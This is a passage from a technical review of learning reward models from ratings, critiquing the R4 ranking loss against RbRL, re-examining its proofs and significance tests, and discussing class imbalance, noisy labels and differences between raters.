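Exact ranks have no useful derivative, so the theorem assumes conditions under which gradient descent cannot work. Kharyal and colleagues point out that a different optimiser could use exact ranks, and they also prove a relaxed version. It allows each soft rank to differ from the ordinary rank by up to δ, where

δ < √2 / (√2 + √n)

The bound, which the paper gives in a longer but equivalent form, is 0.45 for three classes and 0.31 for ten. Under the relaxed theorem, a reward model has a loss of at most δ² if and only if it orders the trajectories correctly.

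The proof has two cases. If the order is right, every rank is within δ of the class number, so the loss is at most δ². If the order is wrong, the least harmful mistake is a swap of two neighbours. Each of the two ranks is then wrong by at least 1 − δ, so the loss is at least 2(1 − δ)²/n, which the bound on δ makes larger than δ².

That reasoning works for a single draw but not for an average over many draws, which is what R4 minimises. Suppose a reward model misorders one pair of the thirty clips, a bad one and a neutral one. The pair appears in 10 of the 1,000 possible draws, and the average loss is 0.0067 if the ranks are otherwise exact. With δ = 0.1, the relaxed theorem allows any loss up to 0.01, so it would include this incorrect reward model. The theorem is true only if every draw must meet the limit separately.

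The size of δ depends on the returns as well as the ranking method. Two equal returns share a soft rank halfway between two ordinary ranks, an error of 0.5, which exceeds the bound whenever there are more than two classes. As evidence for exact ranks, Kharyal and colleagues show the soft ranks of ten random numbers between 0 and 100, with ε = 0.065. Neighbouring numbers in such a list are about 9 apart on average, and the chance that all the gaps exceed 0.065 is 94%. The chance that they all exceed 1, the value of ε used in training, is 39%.

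The proof by Blondel and colleagues also implies that, up to a change of scale, the soft loss has the same solutions as the exact one, so no error bound is necessary. If the soft loss is zero in every draw, the order must be right, because soft ranks never reverse the order of the returns. If a reward model orders all the trajectories correctly, multiplying its rewards by a large enough number makes every gap at least ε, so the loss is exactly zero. The reward model must be free to use the larger scale, which a network with outputs between −1 and 1 cannot always do.

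### Does RbRL exclude the true reward?

Kharyal and colleagues also claim that the true reward always minimises rMSE but may fail to minimise RbRL's loss. The rMSE claim follows from the theorem. For RbRL, they argue that the loss is lowest when each return is at a boundary or the midpoint of its class's interval, and then describe a true reward whose returns are slightly above the midpoint.

The first step is wrong because RbRL's loss pushes the top and bottom classes to the ends of the scale, as its derivative showed, so a return on an inner boundary does not minimise the loss. The counterexample also treats the boundaries as fixed, although RbRL recalculates them from the returns. If every clip in a class has the same return, the counterexample cannot occur in the top and bottom classes, because the normalisation always gives the highest return the value 1 and the lowest the value 0.

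Their conclusion still holds, since giving every clip in a class the same return lowered RbRL's loss on the six clips even after RbRL recalculated the boundaries. If the reward model can represent such returns, a true reward that distinguishes between clips of the same class does not minimise the loss.

The practical harm is smaller than the claim suggests. The clustered reward still orders the classes correctly, so it is also one of rMSE's solutions. It loses only the differences within each class, and a large k weakens the pressure to remove them. Once the classes are far enough apart, rMSE puts no pressure on those differences, but a model trained with it doesn't learn the right ones from the labels either.

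### Noisy labels

The theorem assumes labels without errors, so Kharyal and colleagues add an analysis of noise. They consider one trajectory whose rating varies at random around an average μ. The expected squared error is then

(soft rank − μ)² + variance of the rating

The variance does not depend on the reward model, so the best soft rank is μ. The paper concludes that rMSE recovers the true order as long as the average ratings of the classes are in the right order, even if individual ratings are often wrong.

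This is the same calculation as for regression, and it treats the soft rank as a number that training can set freely for each trajectory. But the soft ranks in a draw have a fixed total and depend on one another, so they generally cannot all equal the average ratings. The label also determines which trajectories appear together in a draw. This second effect can overturn the conclusion, and Kharyal and colleagues say they ignore it.

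Suppose an agent has not yet produced any good clips. The rater labels every neutral clip correctly but calls 10% of the bad clips "good". The average ratings are 0.2 for bad clips and 1 for neutral ones, so according to the analysis, rMSE will rank neutral clips higher. However, every draw contains a bad clip labelled "bad", a neutral clip, and a bad clip labelled "good". If the mislabelled bad clips look like the other bad clips, the average loss with exact ranks is 4/3 whether the neutral clips rank above all the bad ones or below them, so the loss does not favour neutral behaviour over bad.

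The example is extreme because the "good" class contains only mistakes. A few clips that really are good would shift the loss towards the correct order. The example shows that the result depends on how many mistakes each class contains, not only on the average ratings.

### Order without distances

With ε = 1, rMSE is zero for any returns that are in the right order and at least 1 apart. It therefore does not determine the exact distances between classes, which can change which policy is best, as the regression examples showed.

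Training with rMSE can still space the classes equally, as regression with the usual numbers does. If three returns start out equal and can move freely, rMSE lowers the "bad" one and raises the "good" one by equal amounts until the gaps reach ε. A penalty on the size of the rewards also favours equal spacing, because it discourages gaps larger than the loss requires. A network that shares its parameters across clips will not follow this pattern exactly, and a gap that is already larger than ε can stay large. Still, an experimenter who chooses R4 to avoid assuming equal distances may get roughly equal distances because of the optimiser rather than the loss.

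For some uses this doesn't matter. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model for language models only needs to preserve the order of the true rewards, a property the paper calls order consistency. If a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, it will keep the same answer under any reward model that has the right order. The argument does not extend to a robot that maximises an expected sum of rewards over many steps with uncertain outcomes.

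### Pairs and lists made from ratings

A simpler way to fit the order of the classes is to take every pair of clips with different ratings, treat the higher-rated clip as preferred, and minimise the Bradley-Terry loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the Bradley-Terry model the basis of the canonical reward model for language models, so an experimenter can use existing code for pairwise preferences without changing the loss. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had already converted scores to preferences in its simulations of machine translation. It compared two translations by their BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation, and trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on the resulting preferences.

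This approach has the three advantages that Kharyal and colleagues claim for rMSE: it needs no boundaries, never compares two clips of the same class, and works with any number of classes. Its derivative is also largest for the worst errors, where rMSE can be flat. But it never stops pushing correctly ordered clips apart, while rMSE stops once the gap reaches ε.

The simplest version gives every pair the same weight, so common classes dominate, and confusing "good" with "bad" counts no more than confusing "good" with "neutral". To correct both problems, one can divide each pair's loss by the number of pairs between its two classes and multiply it by the difference between their class numbers. The loss then becomes a smooth substitute for the weighted count of misordered pairs that rMSE averages over its draws.

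The Bradley-Terry model assumes that preferences are independent across pairs (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026), but pairs made from ratings are not independent. Thirty ratings give 300 pairs but only 30 separate judgements. If the rater mistakenly calls one of the ten bad clips "good", that clip becomes the preferred one in 19 pairs. The model's probabilities will therefore be more confident than the data justify. rMSE also reuses each rating across draws, but it isn't meant to predict probabilities.

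A listwise loss handles a whole draw at once. The usual choice is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices: first the best of all the items, then the best of those that remain. For one clip from each of three classes, the probability of the correct order is

P = exp(R̂(good)) / (exp(R̂(good)) + exp(R̂(neutral)) + exp(R̂(bad))) × exp(R̂(neutral)) / (exp(R̂(neutral)) + exp(R̂(bad)))

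With returns of 0, 0.4 and 2 for "bad", "neutral" and "good", the two factors are 0.75 and 0.60, so P is 0.45 and the loss, −log P, is 0.80. If the returns of the bad and neutral clips were swapped, the loss would be 1.20. This loss could replace rMSE in R4 without changing the sampling.

Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with RbRL and with methods that collect preferences, but not with a Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce loss on the same ratings. So any advantage over RbRL could come from fitting the order of the classes in general rather than from squared error on soft ranks.

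## Tests of the ranking loss against the cross-entropy loss

Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with RbRL on fixed sets of simulated ratings, in online training on six robot tasks, and on ratings from people. In every test, they scored the final policy on the benchmark's own reward. The test on fixed sets of simulated ratings is the most informative about the loss, because the loss is the only difference between the two methods there.

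### The same ratings with a different loss

The offline test used three simulated tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Inverted Double Pendulum, a cart balances two poles joined end to end. In Half Cheetah, a two-legged robot runs. The simulated teacher used six rating classes on Half Cheetah and four on the other two tasks.

Kharyal and colleagues trained reward models with each loss, using the same trajectories and training procedure. They then trained a policy on each reward model with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and repeated the whole process with five random seeds.

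The table shows the average return at the end of training, with standard deviations. Reacher penalises distance from the target, so its returns are negative and a value closer to zero is better. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. The last column reports a test of the area under the learning curve, which is larger when an agent learns quickly.

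| Task | R4 | RbRL | p, final return | p, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −19.9 ± 3.5 | −39.1 ± 13.0 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 9,212 ± 273 | 8,486 ± 1,240 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| Half Cheetah | 3,638 ± 1,116 | 1,746 ± 1,380 | 0.07 | 0.015 |

R4 is ahead of RbRL in all six comparisons. The clearest gains are in learning speed, where R4's area is more than twice RbRL's on Inverted Double Pendulum and nearly four times RbRL's on Half Cheetah. The evidence on final returns is weaker, since only the gap on Reacher meets the paper's threshold of p < 0.05.

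With five runs per method, the gap between two methods has to be about 1.5 standard deviations to reach p = 0.05. R4's reward on Half Cheetah was twice RbRL's, but the difference did not reach that threshold, so the test could easily miss a real difference.

Beating RbRL also doesn't mean that R4 solved the task. R4's offline policies earned −19.9, which is worse than the −13.3 average for the Reacher trajectories that people rated in the user study. The best of those trajectories earned −2.9.

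The test shows that replacing the loss helped, but not which property of the new loss was responsible. R4 may have gained from fitting the order of the classes or from not pulling clips of the same class together. The scale of the rewards could also matter, because SAC weighs the reward against a bonus for varied actions. rMSE pushes the returns of different classes at least 1 apart, while RbRL's normalisation doesn't fix the scale. The number of training updates, which ranged from 1,000 on Half Cheetah to 15,000 on Reacher, may also have suited one loss better than the other.

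Kharyal and colleagues could have helped to separate these explanations by testing an ordered logit and a Bradley-Terry loss on the same offline ratings, but they tested neither.

### Mislabelled ratings and the number of classes

Kharyal and colleagues tested the effect of rating errors on Inverted Double Pendulum by moving a share of the labels one class up or down, with equal probability. They chose this task because both methods reach similar final returns on it with clean labels. R4 with 80% of the labels moved did about as well as RbRL with 10% moved.

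This is a large difference, although 80% noise of this kind is milder than it sounds. If a label stays where it is when a move would take it off the scale, the average labels for four classes are 0.4, 1, 2 and 2.6 instead of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The averages stay in order, and a "very bad" trajectory never gets a "very good" label. Plain regression on the class numbers should also work despite such errors, because it fits the average label.

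RbRL's weakness is harder to interpret because the method's constant k sets how much label noise the model assumes. A value that works for clean labels may be too high for noisy ones. A fair test would tune k at each noise level, since an experimenter who expected careless raters would do the same.

On Reacher, R4's learning curves hardly changed with the number of classes, while RbRL's changed considerably. Some of RbRL's sensitivity may come from the same constant, k, because adding classes while k is fixed also makes RbRL assume noisier labels. R4 still has a practical advantage here, since it worked without tuning a constant like k.

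### Six tasks with online ratings

The online tests used tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where a policy can score at most 1,000. A two-legged walker has to stand or walk, a four-legged robot has to walk or run, a cheetah-like robot has to run, and a humanoid has to stand.

Besides RbRL, Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with three methods that learn from pairwise preferences. PEBBLE stores past experience and recalculates its rewards whenever the reward model changes. SURF adds artificial variations of the labelled clips, and QPA selects clips generated by recent versions of the policy for labelling. Every method received the same number of labels, although a comparison covers two clips and a rating only one.

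R4 averaged 737 on walker-walk, compared with 77 for RbRL and 627 for QPA. On quadruped-run, RbRL averaged slightly more than R4, 467 to 451. Kharyal and colleagues write in their lay summary that R4 "consistently taught robots to walk, run, and balance better than competing methods". Their claim in the abstract, that R4 matches or outperforms the others, is closer to these results.

R4 and RbRL differed in more than the loss in these tests. R4 collected ratings more often early in training. To choose clips, it sorted the latest 50 trajectories by predicted return and drew a third of its sample from the top 30% and the rest from the other 70%. It then cut a 50-step clip from each sampled trajectory, half the time at random and half where the predicted return was highest. Drawing a third from the top 30% is close to random selection, so the main change is probably the preference for stretches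 with high predicted return. RbRL instead collected ratings for clips on which its reward models disagreed.

Kharyal and colleagues also tested R4 without the schedule and the sampling rule. With both removed, R4 did about as well on two of the three tasks tested, and adding back just one was enough to maintain its performance. When they tried these changes on the other methods, results stayed the same or got worse. The schedule and the sampling rule therefore don't seem to explain most of R4's lead.

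These checks don't cover the number of rating classes, which was unusually high. On walker-walk, the teacher used 16 classes for the first 40 ratings and 10 after that. A rating with 16 classes can carry up to four bits of information, while a comparison can carry only one. A person might not use 16 classes consistently. In White and colleagues' work on RbRL, one of the researchers rated clips of a running robot, and the results were worse with eight classes than with three to seven.

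The spacing of the classes also depended on the true reward. On walker-stand, the early classes had boundaries at 130, 140, 150, 160 and 170, close to the 154 points that PEBBLE's policies finally scored. The teacher could therefore recognise small improvements at the level where an agent might get stuck. On humanoid-stand, the lowest boundary was 0.01, which separates complete failure from the slightest success. Someone without a reward function could not have set these numbers in advance.

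The boundaries extend to 1,000, but the return of a 50-step clip on these tasks is at most 50. The teacher presumably either scaled up the clip's return or used the return of the whole trajectory. If it used the whole trajectory, the label would contain information about behaviour outside the clip.

### Fifty scores from five runs

Kharyal and colleagues ran each method five times on each task. They used Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, and required p < 0.0125 for significance because they compared R4 with four other methods.

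For walker-walk, the reported p-value for the gap between R4 and QPA is 0.005. The gap is 109 points, and the standard deviations are 173 and 199. With five runs each, these figures give a t-statistic of only 0.8 or 0.9, depending on whether the standard deviations were calculated with n or n − 1, and a p-value of about 0.4.

Assuming 50 scores per method does give the reported value, with t = 2.9. It also reproduces the p-values for the gaps between R4 and RbRL on quadruped-walk (0.267) and quadruped-run (0.225). The test most likely treated ten scores from each run as independent. All ten come from the same reward model and training run, so they measure how consistently one policy performs, not how the next training run would turn out.

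The table recalculates the p-values for one comparison on each task, using the printed deviations and five runs per method.

| Task and rival | R4 | Rival | Reported p | p with five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk, QPA | 737 | 627 | 0.005 | 0.43 |
| Walker-stand, QPA | 594 | 215 | below 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Cheetah-run, PEBBLE | 748 | 464 | below 0.001 | 0.04 |
| Quadruped-walk, RbRL | 501 | 438 | 0.267 | 0.76 |
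| Quadruped-run, RbRL | 451 | 467 | 0.225 | 0.74 |
| Humanoid-stand, RbRL | 537 | 5 | below 0.001 | 0.003 |

The recalculation may be slightly too strict. If the printed deviations cover all 50 scores, they include variation between episodes of the same run, and a test on the five run averages could give smaller p-values. But the paper's tests of the area under the learning curve, which are consistent with a sample size of five runs, lead to similar conclusions. For walker-walk against QPA, the p-value for the area under the curve is 0.649.

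Kharyal and colleagues report that R4 had significantly higher final returns than every other method on four tasks and learned significantly faster than all of them on three. At their significance threshold of 0.0125, both claims can hold only on humanoid-stand, if at all.

R4's advantage over RbRL is more robust. On walker-walk, the gap of 660 points is nearly four times the standard deviation of R4's scores, well above the factor of about two required with five runs at this threshold. On cheetah-run, the area under the learning curve is 59,464 for R4 and 9,548 for RbRL (p = 0.003). The difference on humanoid-stand also passes the threshold. The walker-stand result is less secure because R4's scores vary widely, with a standard deviation of 224. Even the 440-point gap between R4 and PEBBLE on that task has a p-value of about 0.02. On the two quadruped tasks, R4 and RbRL show no sign of a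 difference in final return.

### Why RbRL failed on some tasks

RbRL's score of 77 on walker-walk is surprisingly low, since it beat a preference method on Walker in White and colleagues' first tests when it used five or six classes. White and colleagues trained for four million steps, but Kharyal and colleagues trained for only one million, which might explain part of the discrepancy.

Training time is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because RbRL did well on both quadruped tasks in the same experiments. It scored 438 and 467, while PEBBLE scored 107 and 215, and QPA scored 59 and 63. So the implementation evidently works on some tasks and fails almost completely on others.

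The rating classes might explain this pattern. White and colleagues spaced their classes evenly, which on a hard task would put nearly all early clips in the lowest class. RbRL's normalisation handles such one-sided data badly. If RbRL kept its evenly spaced classes in the new experiments, the gap of 537 to 5 on humanoid-stand could be due to the boundary at 0.01 as much as to the loss. Running RbRL with R4's classes would separate the two effects.

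### Agreement with the true reward

Kharyal and colleagues also measured the learned rewards directly with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares how two reward functions rank the same trajectories. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table compares each learned reward with the true one on trajectories from training.

| Task | R4 | RbRL | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
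|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Cheetah-run | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Humanoid-stand | 0.63 | −0.01 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

R4 agrees with the true reward better than the other methods do on two tasks. On cheetah-run, all three preference methods agree with it better than R4 does, yet R4's policies earned 748, against 464 for PEBBLE and 502 for QPA. This result is odd because R4's loss amounts to maximising a rank correlation.

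It may be partly an artefact of the measurement. Each method was probably scored on trajectories from its own training, so the methods would be ranking different sets. An agent that soon learns to run well produces many good trajectories with similar returns, which are harder to rank than the wider range produced by an agent that improves slowly and unevenly. RbRL's coefficient of −0.01 on humanoid-stand has a similar problem, since almost all of its trajectories were failures, which left little to rank.

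Even a fair measure of agreement would not show which policy is better. Fluri, Lang and colleagues point out in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy far worse than the best one. They attribute this mainly to the policy moving during training towards situations that the data did not cover. For cheetah-run, the ranking of past trajectories may therefore matter less than whether the reward model favours faster running when the agent first tries it.

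### Ratings from people

The user study had eight participants, six of whom gave artificial intelligence, machine learning or reinforcement learning as their area of expertise. They rated trajectories on Reacher and on Hopper, in which a one-legged robot must hop forward. Each person chose how many classes to use, from 4 to 12, and could add classes later or skip a trajectory. The average was 6.2 classes on Reacher and 6.6 on Hopper. Kharyal and colleagues trained reward models on 100 ratings per person for each task and ran SAC five times for each person.

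On Hopper, policies trained with R4 averaged 1,410, while those trained with RbRL averaged 724. R4's average was also well above the 826 earned by the best trajectory the human raters saw.

Part of this success may come from the fact that a Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so better trajectories are usually longer. Suppose a reward model always gives 1 per step. Its predicted return is then 400 for a 400-step trajectory and 100 for a 100-step one, and a person would probably also rate the longer one higher. A policy trained on this reward would learn to stay upright for as long as possible. Hopper's true reward includes 1 point for every step the robot stays up, so standing still for a full episode of 1,000 steps earns about 1,000.

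R4's average of 1,410 is higher than that, so at least some of its policies must have learned to move forward as well. Both methods had the same information from the length of the trajectories, so the comparison is still fair. But the result is weaker evidence that R4 learned from people what good hopping looks like.

Reacher doesn't have this problem because its episodes all have the same length. In a pilot study on Reacher with five raters, including two of the paper's authors, R4 did better than RbRL and about as well as it had with error-free simulated ratings. This is encouraging because trajectories in different classes often had similar true returns. But the samples are small, and the number of raters matters more than the number of training runs, since five runs on one person's ratings only show how R4 handles that person's labels.

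No independent group appears to have repeated these experiments by October 2026. Kharyal and colleagues have released their code, the human ratings, and the trajectories with their true returns. Other researchers could fit an ordered logit or a Bradley-Terry loss to the same labels to find out how much of R4's advantage is specific to rMSE.

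## Uneven classes, noisy labels and raters who differ

The ratings that Kharyal and colleagues collected from people were much less tidy than their simulated ones. Some participants put only a single trajectory in one of their classes, and everyone divided the scale differently. A better loss can reduce the harm from such labels, but so can choosing better clips to rate or finding a better way to combine several people's ratings.

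### When almost everything is "bad"

Early in training, a rater might have labelled 90 clips "bad", 8 "neutral" and 2 "good". A random training batch of 16 of these clips would contain only bad clips 16% of the time and no good clips 70% of the time. RbRL's normalisation and class boundaries work poorly on such batches.

Single-class batches are rarer when batches are larger. Luu and colleagues used batches of 512. At that size, half the batches would contain a single class only if about one clip in 700 was not bad. But a few good clips in a batch still hardly affect a loss summed over hundreds of bad ones.

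Luu and colleagues therefore use stratified sampling, which puts clips from every class in each batch, and weight each clip's loss according to how common its class is. With weights inversely proportional to the class counts, each good clip above counts 45 times as much as each bad one, and the three classes have equal influence. If the batches already contain equal numbers from each class, weights based on the whole dataset correct for the imbalance a second time, so the weights should come from the counts in the batch.

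Balancing may lead the reward model to learn irrelevant details of the few clips in a small class. In a batch of 512 split equally among the classes, each of the two good clips appears about 85 times. Balancing also makes labelling mistakes more harmful. If one of the two "good" labels is wrong, the rater has misjudged only about 1% of the bad clips, but half of the "good" class is bad behaviour. R4 has the same weakness because it draws one trajectory from every class, so when a participant put a single trajectory in a class, that trajectory appeared in every draw.

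Resampling also cannot help until the agent has produced a good clip. White and colleagues point out that learning from ratings and learning from preferences both depend on exploration to produce one.

Another remedy is to choose more carefully which trajectories get rated. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) have a teacher score whole trajectories from 0 to 10. Their program groups new trajectories by predicted return, and the teacher scores the one nearest the centre of each group. If eight trajectories have predicted returns of 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 40 and 90, three groups would be the six low ones, the 40 and the 90, and the teacher would score one from each. Three trajectories chosen at random would all be low ones 36% of the time. The method works only once the reward model's predicted returns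 roughly follow the quality of the behaviour.

### Testing the remedies with an AI rater

Luu and colleagues tested their remedies with ratings from Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's vision-language model. In three of their tasks, taken from the MetaWorld simulation benchmark, a robot arm has to sweep a puck into a hole, open a drawer or knock a ball into a goal. Gemini first describes an image of the scene and then rates it, for example as "bad", "average" or "good". Each run used up to 10,000 ratings. Because each rating covers a single image, training the reward model does not require attributing a clip's label to particular steps.

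The full method beat other ways of getting rewards from vision-language models on six of seven kinds of task, including tasks in a simulated kitchen. On a real robot arm, it opened a drawer in 60% of trials, compared with 37% for an agent that received a reward only at the end of each demonstration.

Luu and colleagues removed the changes one at a time on the MetaWorld tasks to find out which ones mattered. Balancing the classes helped most clearly with sweeping the puck and opening the drawer. But they removed stratified sampling and class weights together, so it is unclear whether both are necessary. They also ran each version only three times and report the results as learning curves, which leaves the size of the gain uncertain.

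Balancing the classes also makes sense when people give the ratings, because the imbalance comes from the agent's behaviour and not from who rates it. But people give far fewer ratings than Gemini. With 100 ratings, a rare class may contain only one or two clips, so repeating them has a greater downside.

The errors are less likely to carry over. If each query is separate, Gemini has no memory of earlier images, so its ratings do not drift from fatigue or become stricter as the agent improves. But it may rate the same kind of scene wrongly every time, and collecting more ratings does not average out such an error.

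### Absolute error in place of cross-entropy

To limit the damage from wrong labels, Luu and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the absolute error between the label and the predicted probabilities:

L = Σᵢ |yᵢ − Pᵢ|

Here yᵢ is 1 for the class that the rater chose and 0 for the others. If that class is c, it contributes 1 − P_c to the sum. Each other class contributes its own probability, and those probabilities also add up to 1 − P_c. The loss is therefore

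L = 2(1 − P_c)

The absolute error on a label is at most 2, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit. The derivative of the absolute error is that of cross-entropy multiplied by 2P_c, so it is close to zero when P_c, the probability the model gives the label, is very low.

The table compares the absolute error and RbRL's cross-entropy for the same class-3 clip as before, using five equally wide classes and k = 30.

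| R | Cross-entropy | Its derivative | Absolute error | Its derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1 | −33 | 2.00 | −0.001 |
| 0.3 | 5.3 | −24 | 1.99 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | −12 | 1.63 | −4.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.76 | −0.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 9 | 1.54 | 4.2 |

Suppose the clip is actually terrible and the rater clicked the wrong button. The reward model correctly puts it at 0.1. Absolute error helps here because it leaves that prediction almost unchanged, while cross-entropy pulls it up strongly. But the first row of the table would be the same if the label were right and the reward model wrong, which is common early in training. Absolute error then barely corrects the reward model on the clips it most needs to learn from, just as R4's loss barely corrects a badly misordered pair.

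The absolute error also barely depends on how far off a prediction is. It is 1.99 when a clip is predicted two classes too low and 2.00 when it is predicted three classes too low.

Luu and colleagues justify the loss with a result that Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry published in 2017. The idea is simple. For any prediction, the losses for all n possible labels add up to 2(n − 1), because the probabilities add up to 1. If a share η of the labels switches to one of the other classes at random, the expected loss is

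(1 − ηn/(n − 1)) L + 2η

where L is the loss with the correct label. With three classes and 30% wrong labels, this is 0.55L + 0.6. The reward model that minimises L also minimises this expression, so the noise does not change the solution. With three classes, this holds until two thirds of the labels are wrong.

The argument requires every wrong class to be equally likely. Human ratings don't meet this condition, because a person who hesitates over a "good" clip is much more likely to call it "neutral" than "bad". The protection is also weaker when a label is off by one class. In the row for R = 0.5, the absolute error reduces the label's pull by a factor of less than three.

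The effect of changing the loss also depends on k, which is 1 in Luu and colleagues' formula. With k = 1 and three equally wide classes, the probability of any label stays between 0.22 and 0.43 at every R. Switching from cross-entropy to the absolute error multiplies the derivative by 2P_c, which changes the relative influence of two labels by at most a factor of two, so a wrong label has only slightly more influence under cross-entropy. Luu and colleagues found that the new loss gave the largest improvement over RbRL and attribute this to its robustness to noise. If their program used k = 1, as the formula implies, that robustness can explain only part of the gain.

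The low k may also explain why another remedy, label smoothing, failed. Label smoothing sets the target probability for the rated class slightly below 1. Luu and colleagues tested it on the drawer task with a target of 0.93 for the rated class and 0.03 for each of the others. They suspect it failed because the share of wrong labels is hard to estimate. But a model that can never reach a probability above 0.43 will hardly behave differently when its target falls from 1 to 0.93.

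Liu and colleagues use a form of smoothing that depends on the scores. They turn two scored trajectories into a preference and set the target probability for the one with the higher score to

1 − 1 / (2(gap + 2)²)

where the gap is the difference in scores. The target is 0.944 for a gap of one point and 0.997 for a gap of ten. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these correspond to reward differences of 2.8 and 5.7, so training stops pushing two similar trajectories apart sooner than two very different ones. Liu and colleagues write that the target approaches 0.5 when the scores are similar, but with the constant 2 in the formula, it never falls below 0.875. A one-point gap between two scores therefore still counts as fairly strong evidence, and people's scores are not that precise.

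### How precise people's ratings are

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) measured this precision directly in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*. They recruited 90 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to judge three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half of the workers chose "good" or "bad", and the other half gave a score from 0 to 10. Everyone rated 200 clips, and the second hundred were the same as the first. Three robotics researchers who tried the task beforehand did not notice the repetition.

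Workers who chose between "good" and "bad" gave the same answer both times for 76% of the clips. Workers who gave scores repeated their exact score for only 25%, but their two scores were within one point for 58% of the clips and within two points for 78%. Yu and colleagues conclude that scores are about as consistent as binary feedback if small differences are ignored.

This comparison needs a correction for chance. If people used all the answers equally often, two random scores between 0 and 10 would be within two points of each other 40% of the time, and two random binary answers would agree 50% of the time. By that standard, the scores did slightly better than the binary answers. But people don't use all the answers equally often, so the true chance levels are probably higher for both.

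The same figures give a rough estimate of the noise in a single score. If the errors follow a bell curve, 78% agreement within two points implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A clip that is truly one point better than another would then get the higher score about 69% of the time, and a clip that is three points better would get it about 93% of the time. A one-point difference on an 11-point scale is therefore weak evidence about which clip is better.

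### How many classes to use

Such noise limits the value of a finer scale, and two studies found that using too many classes made results worse. When a member of White and colleagues' team rated clips of a running robot, three to seven classes worked better than two or eight, based on three training runs for each number of classes. They suggest that raters can easily attach a meaning to each of a few classes but struggle to apply a long scale consistently.

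The test used one rater, who knew the purpose of the experiment, and 21 training runs. Because k was fixed, the poor result with eight classes may have come from the loss rather than the rater.

Luu and colleagues asked Gemini to use two, three or four classes. Four worked worst on both tasks they tried. Two worked best for sweeping the puck into the hole, and three for opening the drawer. They explain that a puck is either in the hole or not, but a drawer can be partly open. This seems sensible, and it suggests choosing classes that match visible differences in each task rather than using the same number for every task. They also expect that describing each class more carefully in the prompt could make a finer scale useful.

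In simulations, R4 was less sensitive to the number of classes. Its participants could also choose their own scale, so they didn't have to make distinctions they didn't see. However, a "3" on a four-class scale means something quite different from a "3" on a twelve-class scale.

### When one person's 3 is another's 4

People apply different standards even when they use the same scale. Yu and colleagues had every worker rate the same clips, and each person's scores differed significantly from those of 84% of the others. When workers could choose only "good" or "bad", the figure was 58%.

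In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, Wang and Shah (2018) call such differences miscalibration. A lenient reviewer might give every paper at least 0.6 out of 1, while a strict one never goes above 0.4. The differences can also be less regular. One reviewer's 0.2 might correspond to another's 0.1, while the first reviewer's 0.3 corresponds to the other's 0.9.

The human studies of RbRL and R4 avoided the problem by training a separate reward model for each person, so they don't show how well either method would work with ratings from several people. A company that collects labels from hundreds of annotators usually wants a single reward model, so it has to combine their standards.

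The simplest method is to normalise each rater's scores by subtracting that rater's average and dividing by their standard deviation. If a strict rater gives scores of 0, 1, 1 and 2 and a lenient one gives 2, 3, 3 and 4, both sets become −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4.

Subtracting each rater's average fails if the raters saw clips of different quality. Suppose one person rates clips from early in training as 0, 0 and 1, and another rates much better clips from later as 1, 2 and 2. Subtraction gives −0.33, −0.33 and 0.67 for the first person and −0.67, 0.33 and 0.33 for the second. The best early clip now ranks above every late one. Assigning clips to raters at random prevents this.

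Normalisation also needs enough ratings per person. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, a chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, who tried it on reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". But a reviewer typically scores only a handful of papers. If a person's ratings have a standard deviation of one class, the average of five ratings has a typical error of 0.45 classes, while the average of 100 has an error of 0.1. Langford's experience is therefore less relevant to reward learning, where one person often rates 100 clips or more.

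A more flexible remedy is to keep one reward model for everyone but give each rater separate thresholds. In an ordered logit, this means

P(rater r chooses class j or lower) = logistic(θᵣⱼ − s)

where s is the clip's score from the shared reward model and θᵣⱼ is rater r's threshold above class j. Take a clip with a score of 0.5. A lenient rater with thresholds at −2 and 0 calls it "good" with probability 0.62. A strict rater with thresholds at 0 and 2 does so with probability 0.18 and is more likely to choose "neutral". The model can explain both labels without changing the clip's score.

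This also works when raters saw different clips, as long as the clips have enough in common. If the late clips show faster running, and other ratings show that faster running is better, the model can attribute the higher labels to better clips rather than a lenient rater. If the two raters' clips have nothing in common, there is no way to tell from the data whether the clips were better or the rater was more lenient.

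Similarly, RbRL could calculate its class boundaries separately for each rater, using only that person's clips and label counts. A single set of boundaries for pooled ratings cannot account for people who use the labels in different proportions.

Separate thresholds add many parameters when each person gives only a few ratings. Item-response models, which come from educational testing, use fewer. In a test, the model estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty. For ratings, the clip takes the place of the student, and the rater takes the place of the question:

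P(rater r chooses class j or lower) = logistic(aᵣ(θⱼ + bᵣ − s))

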